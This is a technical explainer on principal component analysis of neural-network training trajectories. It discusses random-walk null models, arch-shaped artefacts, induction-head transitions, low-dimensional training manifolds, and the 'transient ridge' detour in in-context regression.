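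Researchers who simulate proteins had this argument long before neural network researchers did. They apply PCA to the simulated positions of a protein's atoms, and the plots often show an arch. Carroll and colleagues credit a 2000 paper by Hess with proving the cosine result in continuous time. When a user of the simulation program GROMACS asked its mailing list about a "pretty semi-circumference shape" in such a plot, Hess (2004), in *ED analysis*, replied that random diffusion produces this shape. *Covariance analysis*, in the GROMACS manual, now lists "cosine content", a measure of how closely a component matches a cosine, as a useful check.

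In proteins, a good cosine usually suggests that the simulation was too short. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape resemble the pull of a minimum, and a short simulation can end before they have pulled the atoms back. Some researchers suggested that protein motion over short times is essentially noise. *Random Matrix Theory in molecular dynamics analysis* (Palese, 2014) tested this on a small copper-carrying protein called apoCox17, using simulations designed to give strongly cosine-shaped components. The correlations between the protein's movements still contained structure that randomness in a short run could not explain, although the first few components didn't show it. Palese concluded that, despite the cosines, the motion was not really Brownian (a continuous random walk).

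Similar caution applies to influenza, though there a random walk is a serious candidate for the real process. Moore and Ahmed point out that the H3N2 virus shouldn't wander freely, since people's immunity ought to keep it from returning to old strains. They therefore also simulated self-avoiding walks, which reject most steps that come too close to an earlier position. In many dimensions this makes almost no difference, because a free walk almost never comes near its earlier positions anyway. The plot would therefore look the same whether or not natural selection was steering the virus away from old strains.

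Moore and Ahmed estimated that there were at least ten dimensions without relying on the arch. For every gap between years, they divided the average squared distance by the length of the gap. They measured how much this ratio varied and compared the result with 10,000 simulated walks for each number of dimensions. They think 30 or more dimensions is quite likely. A measure like this would also be better than comparing neural network curves by eye.

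### Smooth curves without any noise

Shinn's 2023 paper *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* shows that smoothness is enough to produce waves, even without randomness, as Dyer and Kording explain in their commentary on it. Signals that change slowly over time, or time-shifted copies of one signal, give oscillating components. PCA of ordinary photographs also gives waves, because neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness. Dyer and Kording add that very different data sets can therefore have similar principal components, so the components alone don't identify what produced them.

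*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a case with no noise at all. Every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), scaled by its own factor aᵢ. If all the responses occur at the same time, one component describes the whole population. But researchers often record neurons in separate sessions, where the timing of the response varies a little, so neuron i has a small time shift τᵢ. Its response is then approximately

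aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t).

The derivative z′ rises and then falls below zero, and PCA returns it as a separate component. Larger shifts add the second derivative, which has one more oscillation. The paper reports components resembling these derivatives in real recordings from a memory task and describes them as likely artefacts of pooling the sessions.

The same algebra applies to a network whose outputs all make one smooth change during training, some slightly earlier than others. Here z is an S-shaped curve, and z′ is a single bump that peaks in the middle of the change. PC1 follows the S and PC2 follows the bump, so plotting them against each other gives an arch. Unlike the turn in a random walk, the turn in this arch has a real cause, and its timing is informative. But it falls in the middle of a single transition, and a reader looking for stages would probably mistake it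 for a boundary between two stages.

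## Principal components of model outputs and per-token losses

A plot of a network's parameters during training can consist mostly of movement along flat directions, which changes the weights but hardly affects the outputs. Plotting the outputs instead removes most of this movement.

Rescaling layers can change a network's weights without changing its function. So can reordering the neurons in a layer along with their connections, which gives a distant parameter vector with identical outputs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by treating a network as a function, represented by an infinite list of outputs, one for every possible input. The outputs on a sample of inputs give a finite approximation to that list.

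The sample also puts different architectures in the same space. Networks with 13 million and 13 billion parameters have parameter vectors of different lengths, but both have a loss on each word of the sample. Even runs of the same architecture have little in common in parameter space. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, applied PCA to the weights of networks that differed only in their initialization. The share of variance explained by the top few components fell in proportion to the number of initializations. Unrelated random walks would give the same result, because each new walk adds its own perpendicular directions. But the predictions of such networks stayed close together.

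### Building the matrix

As before, each row of the matrix is a checkpoint. If a network gives m outputs for each of n inputs, a row of predictions has mn entries, as in the definition Hoogland and colleagues use. For an image classifier, the entries are usually probabilities. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so a row covering all of them has 500,000 entries.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability to every possible next token. The per-token loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. Olsson and colleagues ran each checkpoint on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and kept the loss on one token from each text, so each checkpoint's row has 10,000 entries. They chose the token positions at random but used the same ones for every checkpoint and model.

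A token's loss contains less information than the full prediction, since two models can give the correct token the same probability but divide the rest differently among the other tokens. The logarithm also gives some tokens far more influence than others. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, its loss falls by 6.9. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the loss falls by only 0.68. PCA uses squared changes, so the first change counts about a hundred times as much as the second.

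The tutorial from ICLR Blogposts gives an intuition for the components of such a matrix. If a model learns half of the data first and the other half afterwards, PCA should find two large components, because two numbers describe every row. Suppose the loss on each half falls steadily from 1 to 0 in turn. The PC1 score then follows the average loss, which is a straight line. The PC2 score follows the difference between the halves, which rises until the switch and then falls. PC1 accounts for 80% of the variance and PC2 for 20%.

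A turn halfway through also appears when there is no switch. Suppose that the network learns one example per step, taking its loss from 1 to 0 without affecting the others. Each step changes a different column of the matrix, so the steps are perpendicular and equally long. The derivation of the random-walk curve used only that property, so the curve is the same, including the turn in PC2 at half time. Yet this learning is steady and has neither noise nor stages. (The earlier walk along the edges of a cube has the same shape as the losses of a network that learns three examples in turn.)

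With two stages, the PC2 score turns at a sharp corner and no variance remains for PC3. With steady learning, the turn is rounded, and PC3 and later components explain 24% of the variance. In the output trajectory of Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, the first three components explain 56%, 15% and 7%, close to the 61%, 15% and 7% of steady learning.

### The pivot in language models

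In-context learning is a language model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later tokens better. Olsson and colleagues measure it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Attention heads are components that carry information between positions in a text. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the predicted probability of the token that followed it.

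Olsson and colleagues studied how both develop during training. They applied PCA to two groups of transformers, using one matrix for each group so that all the models in it shared axes.

| | Small models | Full-scale models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 12 | 6 |
| Size | 1 to 6 layers | 13 million to 13 billion parameters |
| Checkpoints per model | 200 | 15 (14 for the largest) |
| Spacing | Every 50 steps | Mostly at doublings of the step number |
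| Rows in the matrix | 2,400 | 89 |

In every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning measure rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). In the same window of training, induction heads formed, the loss curve had a small bump, and the path in the PCA plot pivoted. The researchers chose the window from the rate of change of the in-context learning measure, not from the PCA plot, so their choice doesn't explain why the pivot falls within it.

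The timing of the turn alone is weaker evidence for stages in training than it looks. The small models turned at roughly 1 to 3 billion of their 10 billion training tokens, whereas a path without stages would turn halfway through if learning proceeded at a constant rate. But learning usually slows down, so even a path without stages would turn before the halfway point.

The checkpoint times cause a further difficulty for the full-scale models. The middle of the 15 checkpoints is at step 4,096, or about 4.3 billion tokens for the four smaller models in the group. It is the only checkpoint inside the window, which Olsson and colleagues place at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A path that moved equally far in a new direction at every doubling of training steps would also turn at this checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues warn that a coincidence is less surprising with only 15 points in time.

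### The one-layer model as a control

The one-layer model serves as a control. It saw the same training examples in the same order as the deeper small models, and the researchers measured its losses on the same tokens and plotted them on the same axes. Its path has no pivot, it never forms induction heads, and its in-context learning hardly improves. The pivot therefore can't come from the data order, the checkpoint spacing, or the learning rate alone. Ruling out the learning rate is useful because it was still rising until about 1.5 billion tokens, inside the window for small models.

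The models share the same PCA axes, and ten of the twelve small models have more than one layer, so the axes mainly describe how the deeper models change. The missing pivot therefore shows that the one-layer model doesn't change in that way. It doesn't show that PCA curves turn only when there is a stage, because if the one-layer model had its own PCA and its PC1 rose throughout, its PC2 would have to turn somewhere.

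One-layer models could also differ from deeper ones for reasons unrelated to induction heads, and Olsson and colleagues call the comparison weak evidence by itself. They therefore changed the architecture. An ordinary induction head needs two layers of attention, because one head must first copy information about the previous token into each position. Each position has a "key", a vector that attention heads use to decide where to look. The modified "smeared key" models replace the key kⱼ at position j with

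s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets s between 0 and 1. A single layer can now match on the previous token. With this change, the one-layer model developed in-context learning, and the two-layer model developed it earlier than before. This is much better evidence than the original comparison, because the researchers caused the transition in a model that would otherwise have lacked it.

They also connected the movement in loss space to particular tokens. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, models got better at completing "Dursleys" during the window, since the name had appeared before, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

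In a final test, the researchers subtracted the 10,000 losses at the start of the window from those at the end. This gave a direction in the same space as the PCA, but defined by the window rather than by variance. They then removed attention heads from the small models one at a time and compared the resulting changes in loss with this direction. Removing an induction head generally moved the losses the opposite way, partly undoing the transition. In small models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

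The evidence for a real transition in small models is strong, but most of it comes from experiments that changed the architecture or removed heads. The PCA plot also shows that this transition is the main departure from the path the models otherwise follow, measured over a broad sample of tokens not selected for induction. The full-scale models have fewer checkpoints and no head-removal experiments, so the same pivot in their PCA plots is weaker evidence of a transition.

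### Grokking, where the loss already shows the turn

In the grokking example from the ICLR Blogposts tutorial, the turn in the path and the sharp fall in validation loss are not independent observations. The average of each row is an estimate of the validation loss, so when that loss falls suddenly, the rows must start moving differently. If the network had learned the held-out examples steadily, one after another, the PCA plot would still have had a turn but the validation loss would not have dropped suddenly, so the evidence for the transition is the drop rather than the turn.

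The tutorial's second analysis is more independent because it does not use the losses. It fits a hidden Markov model to summary statistics of the weights, such as their norms and variances, and assigns each checkpoint to one of several unobserved states. The fitted model divided training into three phases that roughly match memorization, generalization and convergence. A hidden Markov model can also divide a steady trend into consecutive phases, so the match with the loss is more informative than the number of phases.

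### Many networks on one manifold

Mao and colleagues make a claim about shared training paths rather than stages. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations and saved each network about 70 times during training. After removing failed runs, they had 151,407 checkpoints. The networks had 0.3 to 44 million parameters and included fully connected networks, several convolutional designs and a vision transformer. Configurations also differed in optimizer, batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and random initialization.

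Since the outputs are probabilities, they measured how far apart two networks u and v are with the Bhattacharyya distance. For N images it is

d(u, v) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pᵤ(c|n) pᵥ(c|n)),

where p(c|n) is the probability that a network gives to class c for image n. Two special points help with reading the plots. "Ignorance" gives every class the same probability, and "truth" gives the correct class a probability of 1. With ten classes they are ½ log 10 = 1.15 apart. A network's distance from truth is half its cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers.

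Ordinary PCA needs only the squared distances between points. The method that Mao and colleagues use, intensive PCA or InPCA, puts Bhattacharyya distances in their place:

1. Collect the distances between all pairs of checkpoints in a matrix D.
2. Subtract the row and column means, add back the overall mean, and multiply by −½.
3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and order them by the absolute size of the eigenvalue.

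Some eigenvalues can be negative, because these distances don't always fit ordinary geometry. For example, on the shortest path from ignorance to truth in the space of probabilities, the network becomes more confident about every image at the same rate. The ends of this path are 1.15 apart, and its midpoint is 0.21 from each. If these were squared distances, the three points would form a triangle with two sides of √0.21 = 0.46 and a third of √1.15 = 1.07, which is impossible because the two shorter sides add up to only 0.92. InPCA solves this by giving the midpoint a coordinate whose square is subtracted, rather than added, when computing squared distances.

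All images improve together along this path, so it has no stages. Its second component, computed from the path alone, still has a negative eigenvalue, and the score on that component turns at the midpoint. The second component in the CIFAR-10 plot also has a negative eigenvalue, so a turn along it would need other evidence before it could be read as a stage.

### How surprising three dimensions are

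Mao and colleagues report "explained stress", which for the first d components is

1 − √(Σ_{k>d} Λₖ² / Σₖ Λₖ²),

where Λₖ is the k-th eigenvalue. On the training images, three components explained 76% and fifty explained 98%. On test images the figures were 63% and 95%. For a smaller set of 792 checkpoints trained on ImageNet, three components explained 84%.

These percentages measure explained stress, which squares the eigenvalues and so gives the largest ones more influence than they have in a share of variance. In three dimensions, a single long random walk would have an explained stress of about 92%, although its first three components hold only 83% of the variance. A figure of 76% would therefore be unsurprising for one run, but it is remarkable for 2,296 configurations together, because the explained stress for that many unrelated random walks would be well under 1%.

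Nearly all the networks start close to ignorance, and the successful ones end close to truth. To test how much of the low-dimensional structure this explains, Mao and colleagues built a new embedding from just four points: ignorance, truth, and averages of the networks at an early and a late point between them. The new embedding preserved the distances between networks about as well as the first eight components of the original, once networks that had strayed far from the main group were left out. Mao and colleagues suggest that the networks learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last. A common start, end and order of learning are enough to produce this structure, even if training has no distinct stages.

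The choice of distance also affects the projection. In ordinary PCA on the same predictions, three components captured 91% of the variance. However, the projection showed marked differences between architectures whose paths are close in Bhattacharyya distance, and it hid a cloud of networks that had left the main path.

Mao and colleagues did not compare their results with a random walk, but they made several other comparisons:

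- **Random labels.** Networks trained to fit randomly assigned labels also followed low-dimensional paths, so learnable patterns in the labels aren't necessary. When the researchers then trained these networks on the correct labels, most came close to the ordinary paths within three passes through the data.
- **Unstructured inputs.** The paths were still low-dimensional for synthetic data with equal variance in every direction. Structure in the inputs mattered more when networks started from very different predictions, because it made their paths merge quickly.
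- **Single moments.** In the synthetic experiments, 200 networks with widely different starting predictions did not lie in a low-dimensional space at the start, or after 0.5% of training. Their full trajectories did.

The last comparison suggests that the few dominant dimensions come from movement the networks share over time rather than from similarity between them at each moment. A smooth path without stages would produce such movement.

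The follow-up paper, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, provides a case in which the whole path can be calculated. It studies linear regression, where the vector r of prediction errors follows

r(t) = (I − ηK)ᵗ r(0).

Here, I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, and K contains the inner products between the inputs, divided by the number of inputs. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. Each component of the error therefore shrinks exponentially, some much faster than others, with no clear boundaries between stages. The trajectories are still low-dimensional when the eigenvalues of K fall off quickly.

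Linear classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 in the same paper swept out a region of prediction space similar to that of deep networks. Axes computed only from the linear models represented the deep networks well, though somewhat less well than axes computed from the deep networks themselves. A linear classifier has no hidden layers in which a mechanism such as an induction head could form, so a low-dimensional path through prediction space is not evidence that such a mechanism has formed.

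## Comparing the curves of runs trained on different data

One can test whether a turn reflects learning by changing what the network has to learn and seeing whether the turn moves. Carroll and colleagues did this with 24 transformers that differed only in the variety of their training data. Their task has two known good solutions, so one can check what the axes of the plot stand for.

### A task with two known solutions

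The task is in-context linear regression. A hidden vector t of eight numbers, itself called a task, defines a sequence of 16 examples. Each example has a random input x, also eight numbers, and a label

y = t·x + noise,

where the noise has variance σ² = 0.125. The network sees the earlier examples and the next input, and has to predict the next label. Since t changes from one sequence to the next, the network has to work it out from the examples every time.

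*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used a version in which all the training tasks come from a fixed list of M vectors, drawn once from a standard normal distribution. M is called the task diversity. The paper compared trained networks with two ideal predictors, each of which estimates t and then predicts t·x.

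The first is ridge regression, which is least squares with a slight pull towards zero. If the rows of X are the inputs seen so far and Y holds their labels, its estimate is

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY.

Ridge does not use the list. It is the best possible predictor when every sequence has a new task drawn from the normal distribution, so it generalizes to tasks not seen in training.

The memorizing predictor averages the M tasks on the list and weights each by how well it fits the examples so far:

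Σₘ wₘtₘ / Σₘ wₘ, where wₘ = exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − tₘ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

For any finite M, this is the best possible predictor on the training distribution.

Suppose tasks are single numbers, the list contains only 1 and −1, and the network has seen one example, x = 1 with y = 0.5. The weights are e⁻¹ and e⁻⁹, so the memorizing predictor estimates the task as 0.999. Ridge estimates 0.5/1.125 = 0.44. The memorizing predictor is almost exactly right if the task came from the list, but ridge is much closer if the task is a new one with value 0.5.

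As M grows, the list fills the space of tasks more densely and the two predictors agree more often. Memorizing still lowers the training loss, but by less and less.

Training on a finite list should therefore lead to the memorizing predictor. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, found that some networks approached ridge first. Their loss on new tasks fell until it matched that of ridge, then rose again as training continued. In a noisier version of the task, this happened for M between 128 and 2,048. Carroll and colleagues call this pattern "transient ridge".

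### Twenty-four runs in one PCA

Carroll and colleagues trained one network for each of 24 values of M, from 1 to 32,768 and infinity (a fresh task for every sequence). Each shorter task list is the beginning of every longer one. All the networks started from the same parameters and trained for 150,000 steps with Adam. The learning rate rose for the first 50,000 steps and then stayed constant. The researchers saved 2,203 checkpoints of each network.

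They ran every checkpoint on the same 512 sequences, generated by the first task on the list. Because the lists are nested, this task is in every network's training data. They then stacked the outputs of all 24 runs in one matrix, with 52,872 rows and 8,192 columns, and applied PCA to it, a method called joint trajectory PCA. Olsson and colleagues had stacked models of different sizes in a similar way, but here the architecture is fixed and the data vary.

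In a PCA of a single run, PC2 must turn if PC1 rises throughout. A joint PCA of stacked runs does not force a turn in each run, because the scores only have to be uncorrelated over all the runs together. For example, two runs might start at (0, 0) and move in straight lines, one through (2, 1) to (4, 2) and the other through (2, −1) to (4, −2). PC1 is then the horizontal axis, with 62% of the variance, and PC2 is the vertical axis, with 38%. The PC2 score rises throughout the first run and falls throughout the second, so the positive correlation with PC1 in the first run cancels the negative one in the second.

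The researchers then projected the two ideal predictors onto the same axes. They had computed the axes without using either predictor, so both can serve as reference points.

### The detour through ridge

At low M, the curves run directly to the memorizing predictor. As M increases, they bend further towards ridge before turning away to the memorizing predictor for their own M. At M = 362 and above, they go to ridge and stay there.

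PC1 follows the loss on the shared task and roughly measures progress. PC2 separates the ridge predictor from the memorizing predictors. Its turning points coincide with the minimum of the out-of-distribution loss, which Carroll and colleagues measured on a separate set of 512 sequences with new tasks.

| Task diversity M | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Closest predictor at the end |
|---|---|---|
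| 4 | 40 | Memorizing |
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorizing |
| 32 | 3,180 | Memorizing |
| 46 | 3,300 | Memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | Between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge |
| Infinity | 150,000 | Ridge |

The full detour appears for M from 16 to 128. The loss on new tasks dips partially at M = 6 and 8, and rises partially after its minimum at M = 182 and 256. The step at which the minimum occurs hardly changes between M = 16 and M = 46, then jumps from 3,300 to 9,200 at M = 64. A loss curve with a long, flat bottom could produce such a jump, because a small change in the curve can move its lowest point a long way.

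Where the runs end helps explain why PC2 matches the two predictors. The PCA excluded the ideal predictors but included networks that imitate them. Twelve of the 24 runs end near a memorizing predictor and ten end near ridge, so the difference between these endpoints is a large source of variance. PCA would probably have found a similar axis even if no run had made a detour. The axis is easier to trust because the finished networks give it a meaning, which would have to be guessed in a PCA of one run. A turn along PC2 means that a network moved towards where the high-M networks end up and then moved away.

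The contributions of individual predictions fit this reading. The two predictors differ most when there are few examples, because assumptions about which tasks are likely matter more in that case. Of the 16 predictions in each sequence, the third, fourth and fifth contribute most to PC2. The first two contribute strongly to PC3, and the later ones contribute mostly to PC4.

The first two components hold only 27.5% of the variance, so a curve that passes close to ridge in the plot might be far from it in the other dimensions. Carroll and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between each network's predictions and those of the two predictors without any projection. This confirmed which networks resemble ridge at their lowest out-of-distribution loss. (The plane does hide part of the story. For M = 128, the departure from ridge is sharpest in the plot of PC2 against PC4.)

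The result is fairly robust. Using 16 sequences instead of 512 gave similar curves, and so did using three smaller transformers. However, the researchers trained only one network for each M and architecture, and they show the match between turns and loss minima in plots of smoothed curves.

### Why turns that shift are stronger evidence

Carroll and colleagues say they treat the turn as meaningful only because the out-of-distribution loss is consistent with it.

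That agreement would be weaker evidence in a single run, because a turn and a loss minimum both tend to fall early, when networks learn fastest. Coincidence is a much poorer explanation when a dozen or so runs turn at different times. Anything the runs all share can also be ruled out as the cause of their differences. For example, the learning rate schedule is the same for every M, so it can't explain why the turn comes at step 2,570 in one run and step 14,700 in another. A single run would leave the schedule as a possible cause, because all the turns from M = 16 to M = 128 happen in the first tenth of training, while the learning rate is still rising.

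The runs' paths have different shapes, which suggests that changing M does more than slow training down. Some go straight to a memorizing predictor, some bend towards ridge first, and some never leave it. A difference in speed also wouldn't explain why the loss on new tasks is lowest at the bend. Later turns at higher M wouldn't be enough to show that the bend is real, because they would also appear if the bend were an artefact and every run followed the same path at its own speed.

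The two measurements are not fully independent, since both come from the outputs of the same checkpoints, and a network that behaves like ridge on the shared task will probably do so on new tasks. But the loss is computed on other sequences and compares the predictions with correct answers, which PCA never uses. The agreement between the two measurements is therefore good evidence that the turn corresponds to a real change in what the network does.

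Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same detour without PCA. If d(h, G) is the distance from the network h to the generalizing predictor, d(h, M) its distance to the memorizing one, and d(G, M) the distance between the two, they compute

½ · (1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)).

This is 0 when the network matches the generalizing predictor and 1 when it matches the memorizing one. At intermediate task diversity, the value starts closer to 0 and later rises towards 1, in linear regression and in two other tasks. In one of those two, guessing the mix of colours in an urn, the time taken to cross 0.5 grows faster than linearly with the number of training tasks.

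When the candidate solutions are known, this measure is simpler than PCA and avoids the problem of Lissajous curves. PCA, however, can find an axis along which the runs differ before anyone has written the solutions down. Someone still has to work out what the axis represents, which the ideal predictors made easy here.

### A null model with many walks

A single random walk, for which two components give 76%, is an unfair baseline for the 27.5% figure, because 24 runs can differ in far more ways than one. A better baseline extends the calculation of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein to 24 independent walks from the same starting point, each with n evenly spaced checkpoints.

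We measure positions from the common start. As before, each step has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, now including those in other walks. Two positions in the same walk, after s and t steps, share their first min(s, t) steps, so their inner product is min(s, t). Positions in different walks have inner product zero. The matrix of inner products therefore has 24 identical blocks, one for each walk, and zeros everywhere else.

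For large n, the largest eigenvalue of a block is about 4n²/π², and its eigenvector is a quarter of a sine wave, sin(πt/2n). The diagonal of the block adds up to about n²/2. The leading direction of each walk thus holds

(4/π²) / (1/2) = 8/π² = 81%

of that walk's squared distance from the start. (The familiar 61% is for distances from the walk's own mean.) But it holds only a twenty-fourth of this in the pooled data, which is 3.4%. Two such directions hold 6.8%, and subtracting the overall mean raises this slightly, to 6.9%. The observed 27.5% is about four times as much.

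This null model also predicts different curves. After centring, 23 components tie for the largest variance, and each walk's score on any of them is a multiple of the same quarter wave, which moves away from its starting value, slows down and does not turn back. Independent walks therefore do not reproduce even the simplest feature of the plot.

Real runs are far from independent, though. These networks have the same starting parameters, architecture and learning-rate schedule, and their task lists overlap. Ten of them end up near the same predictor. The other assumptions fail too. Learning slows over time, whereas the steps of the walk do not shrink. The saved checkpoints are crowded towards the start of training, and the researchers found that this spacing changes the curves. The matrix also has more rows than columns, so the steps can't all be perpendicular.

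Dropping independence is enough to explain the variance share. Suppose that a fraction c of the squared length of every step is common to all 24 walks and the rest is private to each. The common part then has components with eigenvalues

(1 + 23c) · n²/(π²k²), for k = 1, 2, 3, …,

and the total variance is

n² · [(1 + 23c)/6 + 23(1 − c)/2].

With c = 0.61, PC1 holds 21.8% of the variance and PC2 holds 5.4%, together 27%. Random walks with about three fifths of their movement in common therefore reproduce the observed share of variance, without any learning or stages. That much common movement would not be surprising in networks that learn to solve nearly the same problem from the same starting point.

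In this second model, however, the shared movement brings back the usual arch, and PC2 turns at half time in all 24 walks. Neither model produces turns that move with M or contains anything that would align the turns with a separately measured loss. The case for transient ridge therefore depends on the differences between the runs, and the 27.5% adds very little to it.

### Why the networks leave ridge

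Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They borrow it from a theory of Bayesian inference, in which the preferred solution after n samples is approximately the one with the smallest value of

nℓ + λ log n.

Here ℓ is the solution's loss and λ is its local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of complexity. The loss term grows faster with n than the complexity term, so a simple solution can be preferred at small n and a more accurate one at large n. If the memorizing solution has an LLC 20 higher than ridge and a loss 0.01 lower, ridge is preferred up to about 20,000 samples. If the loss difference is only 0.001, as it might be with a longer list of tasks, ridge is preferred up to about 250,000, which fits the later turns at higher M.

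Their measurements partly support the explanation. The difference in loss between the two predictors shrinks as M rises. Among networks that end near a memorizing predictor, the estimated LLC rises with M and passes that of the ridge networks at about the value of M where the detours begin. But the estimate levels off above M = 32, which surprised the researchers. They suggest those networks may not have fully memorized their tasks.

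They also estimated the LLC during training. For some of the lower intermediate values of M, the LLC jumps at about the time the network leaves ridge, as the explanation predicts. At higher intermediate values, the jump is weaker or not visible. A general fall in the LLC across all the runs at that time could be hiding it, or there could be no jump.

The theory describes Bayesian inference, and nobody has shown that gradient descent makes the same trade-off. The LLC also depends on the architecture, so it can't be measured for the ideal predictors, only for networks that imitate them. Wurgaft and colleagues think this is why the analysis stays qualitative. They propose a similar trade-off but estimate each predictor's complexity from how far a file-compression program can shrink its code and data. With three fitted constants, their formula tracks the position of networks between the two predictors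 very closely, with a correlation of 0.99 for linear regression.

The theory also predicts that every network trained on a finite list will eventually leave ridge, but the networks with M of 362 or more never did. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training as possible explanations, but reach no conclusion. Too little training is plausible, since Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with many tasks were still moving slowly towards the memorizing predictor. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), which studies a different sequence task, reports that above roughly 256 training tasks a network memorizes only some of them. Transience might then fade gradually as M rises.

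*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers a rival explanation of the same turn, without competition between solutions. It treats ridge as an unfinished version of the memorizing predictor. The paper studies kernel regression, which fits a weighted combination of fixed features and can't develop new internal mechanisms. Turnbull and Simon split the memorizing predictor into polynomial terms of increasing degree. The first-degree term predicts from the average of the training tasks. Adding the third-degree terms gives something close to ridge, and the higher terms encode the particular tasks on the list. Kernel regression learns the terms roughly in order of degree as it gets more data, so it passes near ridge on its way to memorizing.

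They also tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, all trained on 256 tasks. The higher terms depend on how far the list of tasks departs from a normal distribution, so the researchers altered the lists to reduce or remove one kind of departure, kurtosis, which is an excess or shortage of extreme values. The transformers left ridge later when the lists had 30% of the usual kurtosis, and stayed near ridge throughout training when they had none. This is stronger evidence about the cause than the comparison across M, because the time at which the transformers leave ridge changes while the number of tasks stays the same. It doesn't rule out the trade-off between loss and complexity, since there is also less to gain from memorizing a list without the higher terms. The theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs.

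The two accounts differ on whether the turn is the boundary of a stage. If ridge and memorizing are separate mechanisms, the turn is where one starts to replace the other. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2025) did find two competing strategies inside a network trained on a related classification task, although they shared some of their parts. If ridge is an early approximation to the memorizing predictor, a single process runs throughout, and the turn is only when further learning begins to hurt performance on new tasks. Joint PCA of the outputs can't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict a bend towards ridge, a later departure at higher M, and a minimum in the out-of-distribution loss at the turn.

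## How centring, checkpoint spacing and choice of coordinates change the curve

Two researchers can apply PCA to the same training run and get different curves, because each must first choose what to subtract from the rows of the matrix, which checkpoints to include and which numbers to record. Most of these choices also change the curve of a random walk, so a fair comparison needs a null model processed the same way.

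### Measuring from the start instead of the mean

Standard PCA subtracts the mean row. Some researchers subtract the initial parameters instead, which is called uncentred PCA. Its components maximize squared distance from the starting point rather than spread around the mean.

For a random walk, this changes both the shares and the shape. The null model of 24 independent walks already used the leading component of a walk measured from its start. The other components follow from the same inner products, which are min(s, t) for the positions after s and t of n steps. If n is large, we can treat t as continuous, and an eigenvector u with eigenvalue λ satisfies

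∫₀ⁿ min(s, t) u(s) ds = λ u(t).

Differentiating once with respect to t gives ∫ₜⁿ u(s) ds = λ u′(t), and differentiating again gives −u(t) = λ u″(t). The solutions are therefore waves. Setting t = 0 in the original equation shows that u(0) = 0, and setting t = n in the first derivative shows that u′(n) = 0. The waves that meet both conditions are

u(t) = sin((k − ½)πt/n), with λₖ = n²/(π²(k − ½)²).

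The squared distances from the start add up to about n²/2, so component k accounts for 8/(π²(2k − 1)²) of that total, or 81% for PC1 and 9% for PC2.

| Random walk | Centred PCA | Uncentred PCA from the start |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 share | 61% | 81% |
| PC1 and PC2 together | 76% | 90% |
| PC1 score | Half a cosine wave | Quarter of a sine wave |
| PC2 turns after | One half of the walk | One third of the walk |

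In a walk of 1,000 steps, leaving out the centring moves the turn in PC2 from step 500 to step 333.

The same shares apply when displacements are measured from the end of the walk, because a random walk run backwards is also a random walk. Li and colleagues subtracted the final parameters and found 40% to 90% of the variation in two components. For comparison, a random walk would give 90% if they did no further centring, or 76% if their PCA routine centred the data again, as many do by default.

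A joint PCA of several runs can subtract either one common mean or a separate mean for each run. For example, suppose two straight runs go from (0, 0) to (4, 2) and from (0, 0) to (4, −2), with checkpoints at the start, midpoint and end of each. With a common mean, the vertical axis accounts for 38% of the variance. Using separate means reduces this to 20%, because it removes the difference between the runs' average positions.

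### A training run described as one-dimensional

Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, used uncentred PCA on a transformer with 51 million parameters. Xu trained the network twice, from different random seeds, for 10,000 steps on short stories mixed with a second task, which was to recall a value paired with a codeword. Xu saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, giving 51 per run. In each of the network's eight blocks, PC1 accounted for between 78% and 81% of the squared distance from the start. Xu calls the trajectory "overwhelmingly one-dimensional" and names its main direction the backbone.

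A random walk with 50 steps gives 81%. Xu also analysed all the blocks together after dividing each row by its length, so that checkpoints near the start counted as much as distant ones. PC1 then held about 71% and PC2 about 12%. The same procedure on a random walk gives about 70% and 13%, so Xu's shares are not evidence that the training path was closer to one-dimensional than a random walk.

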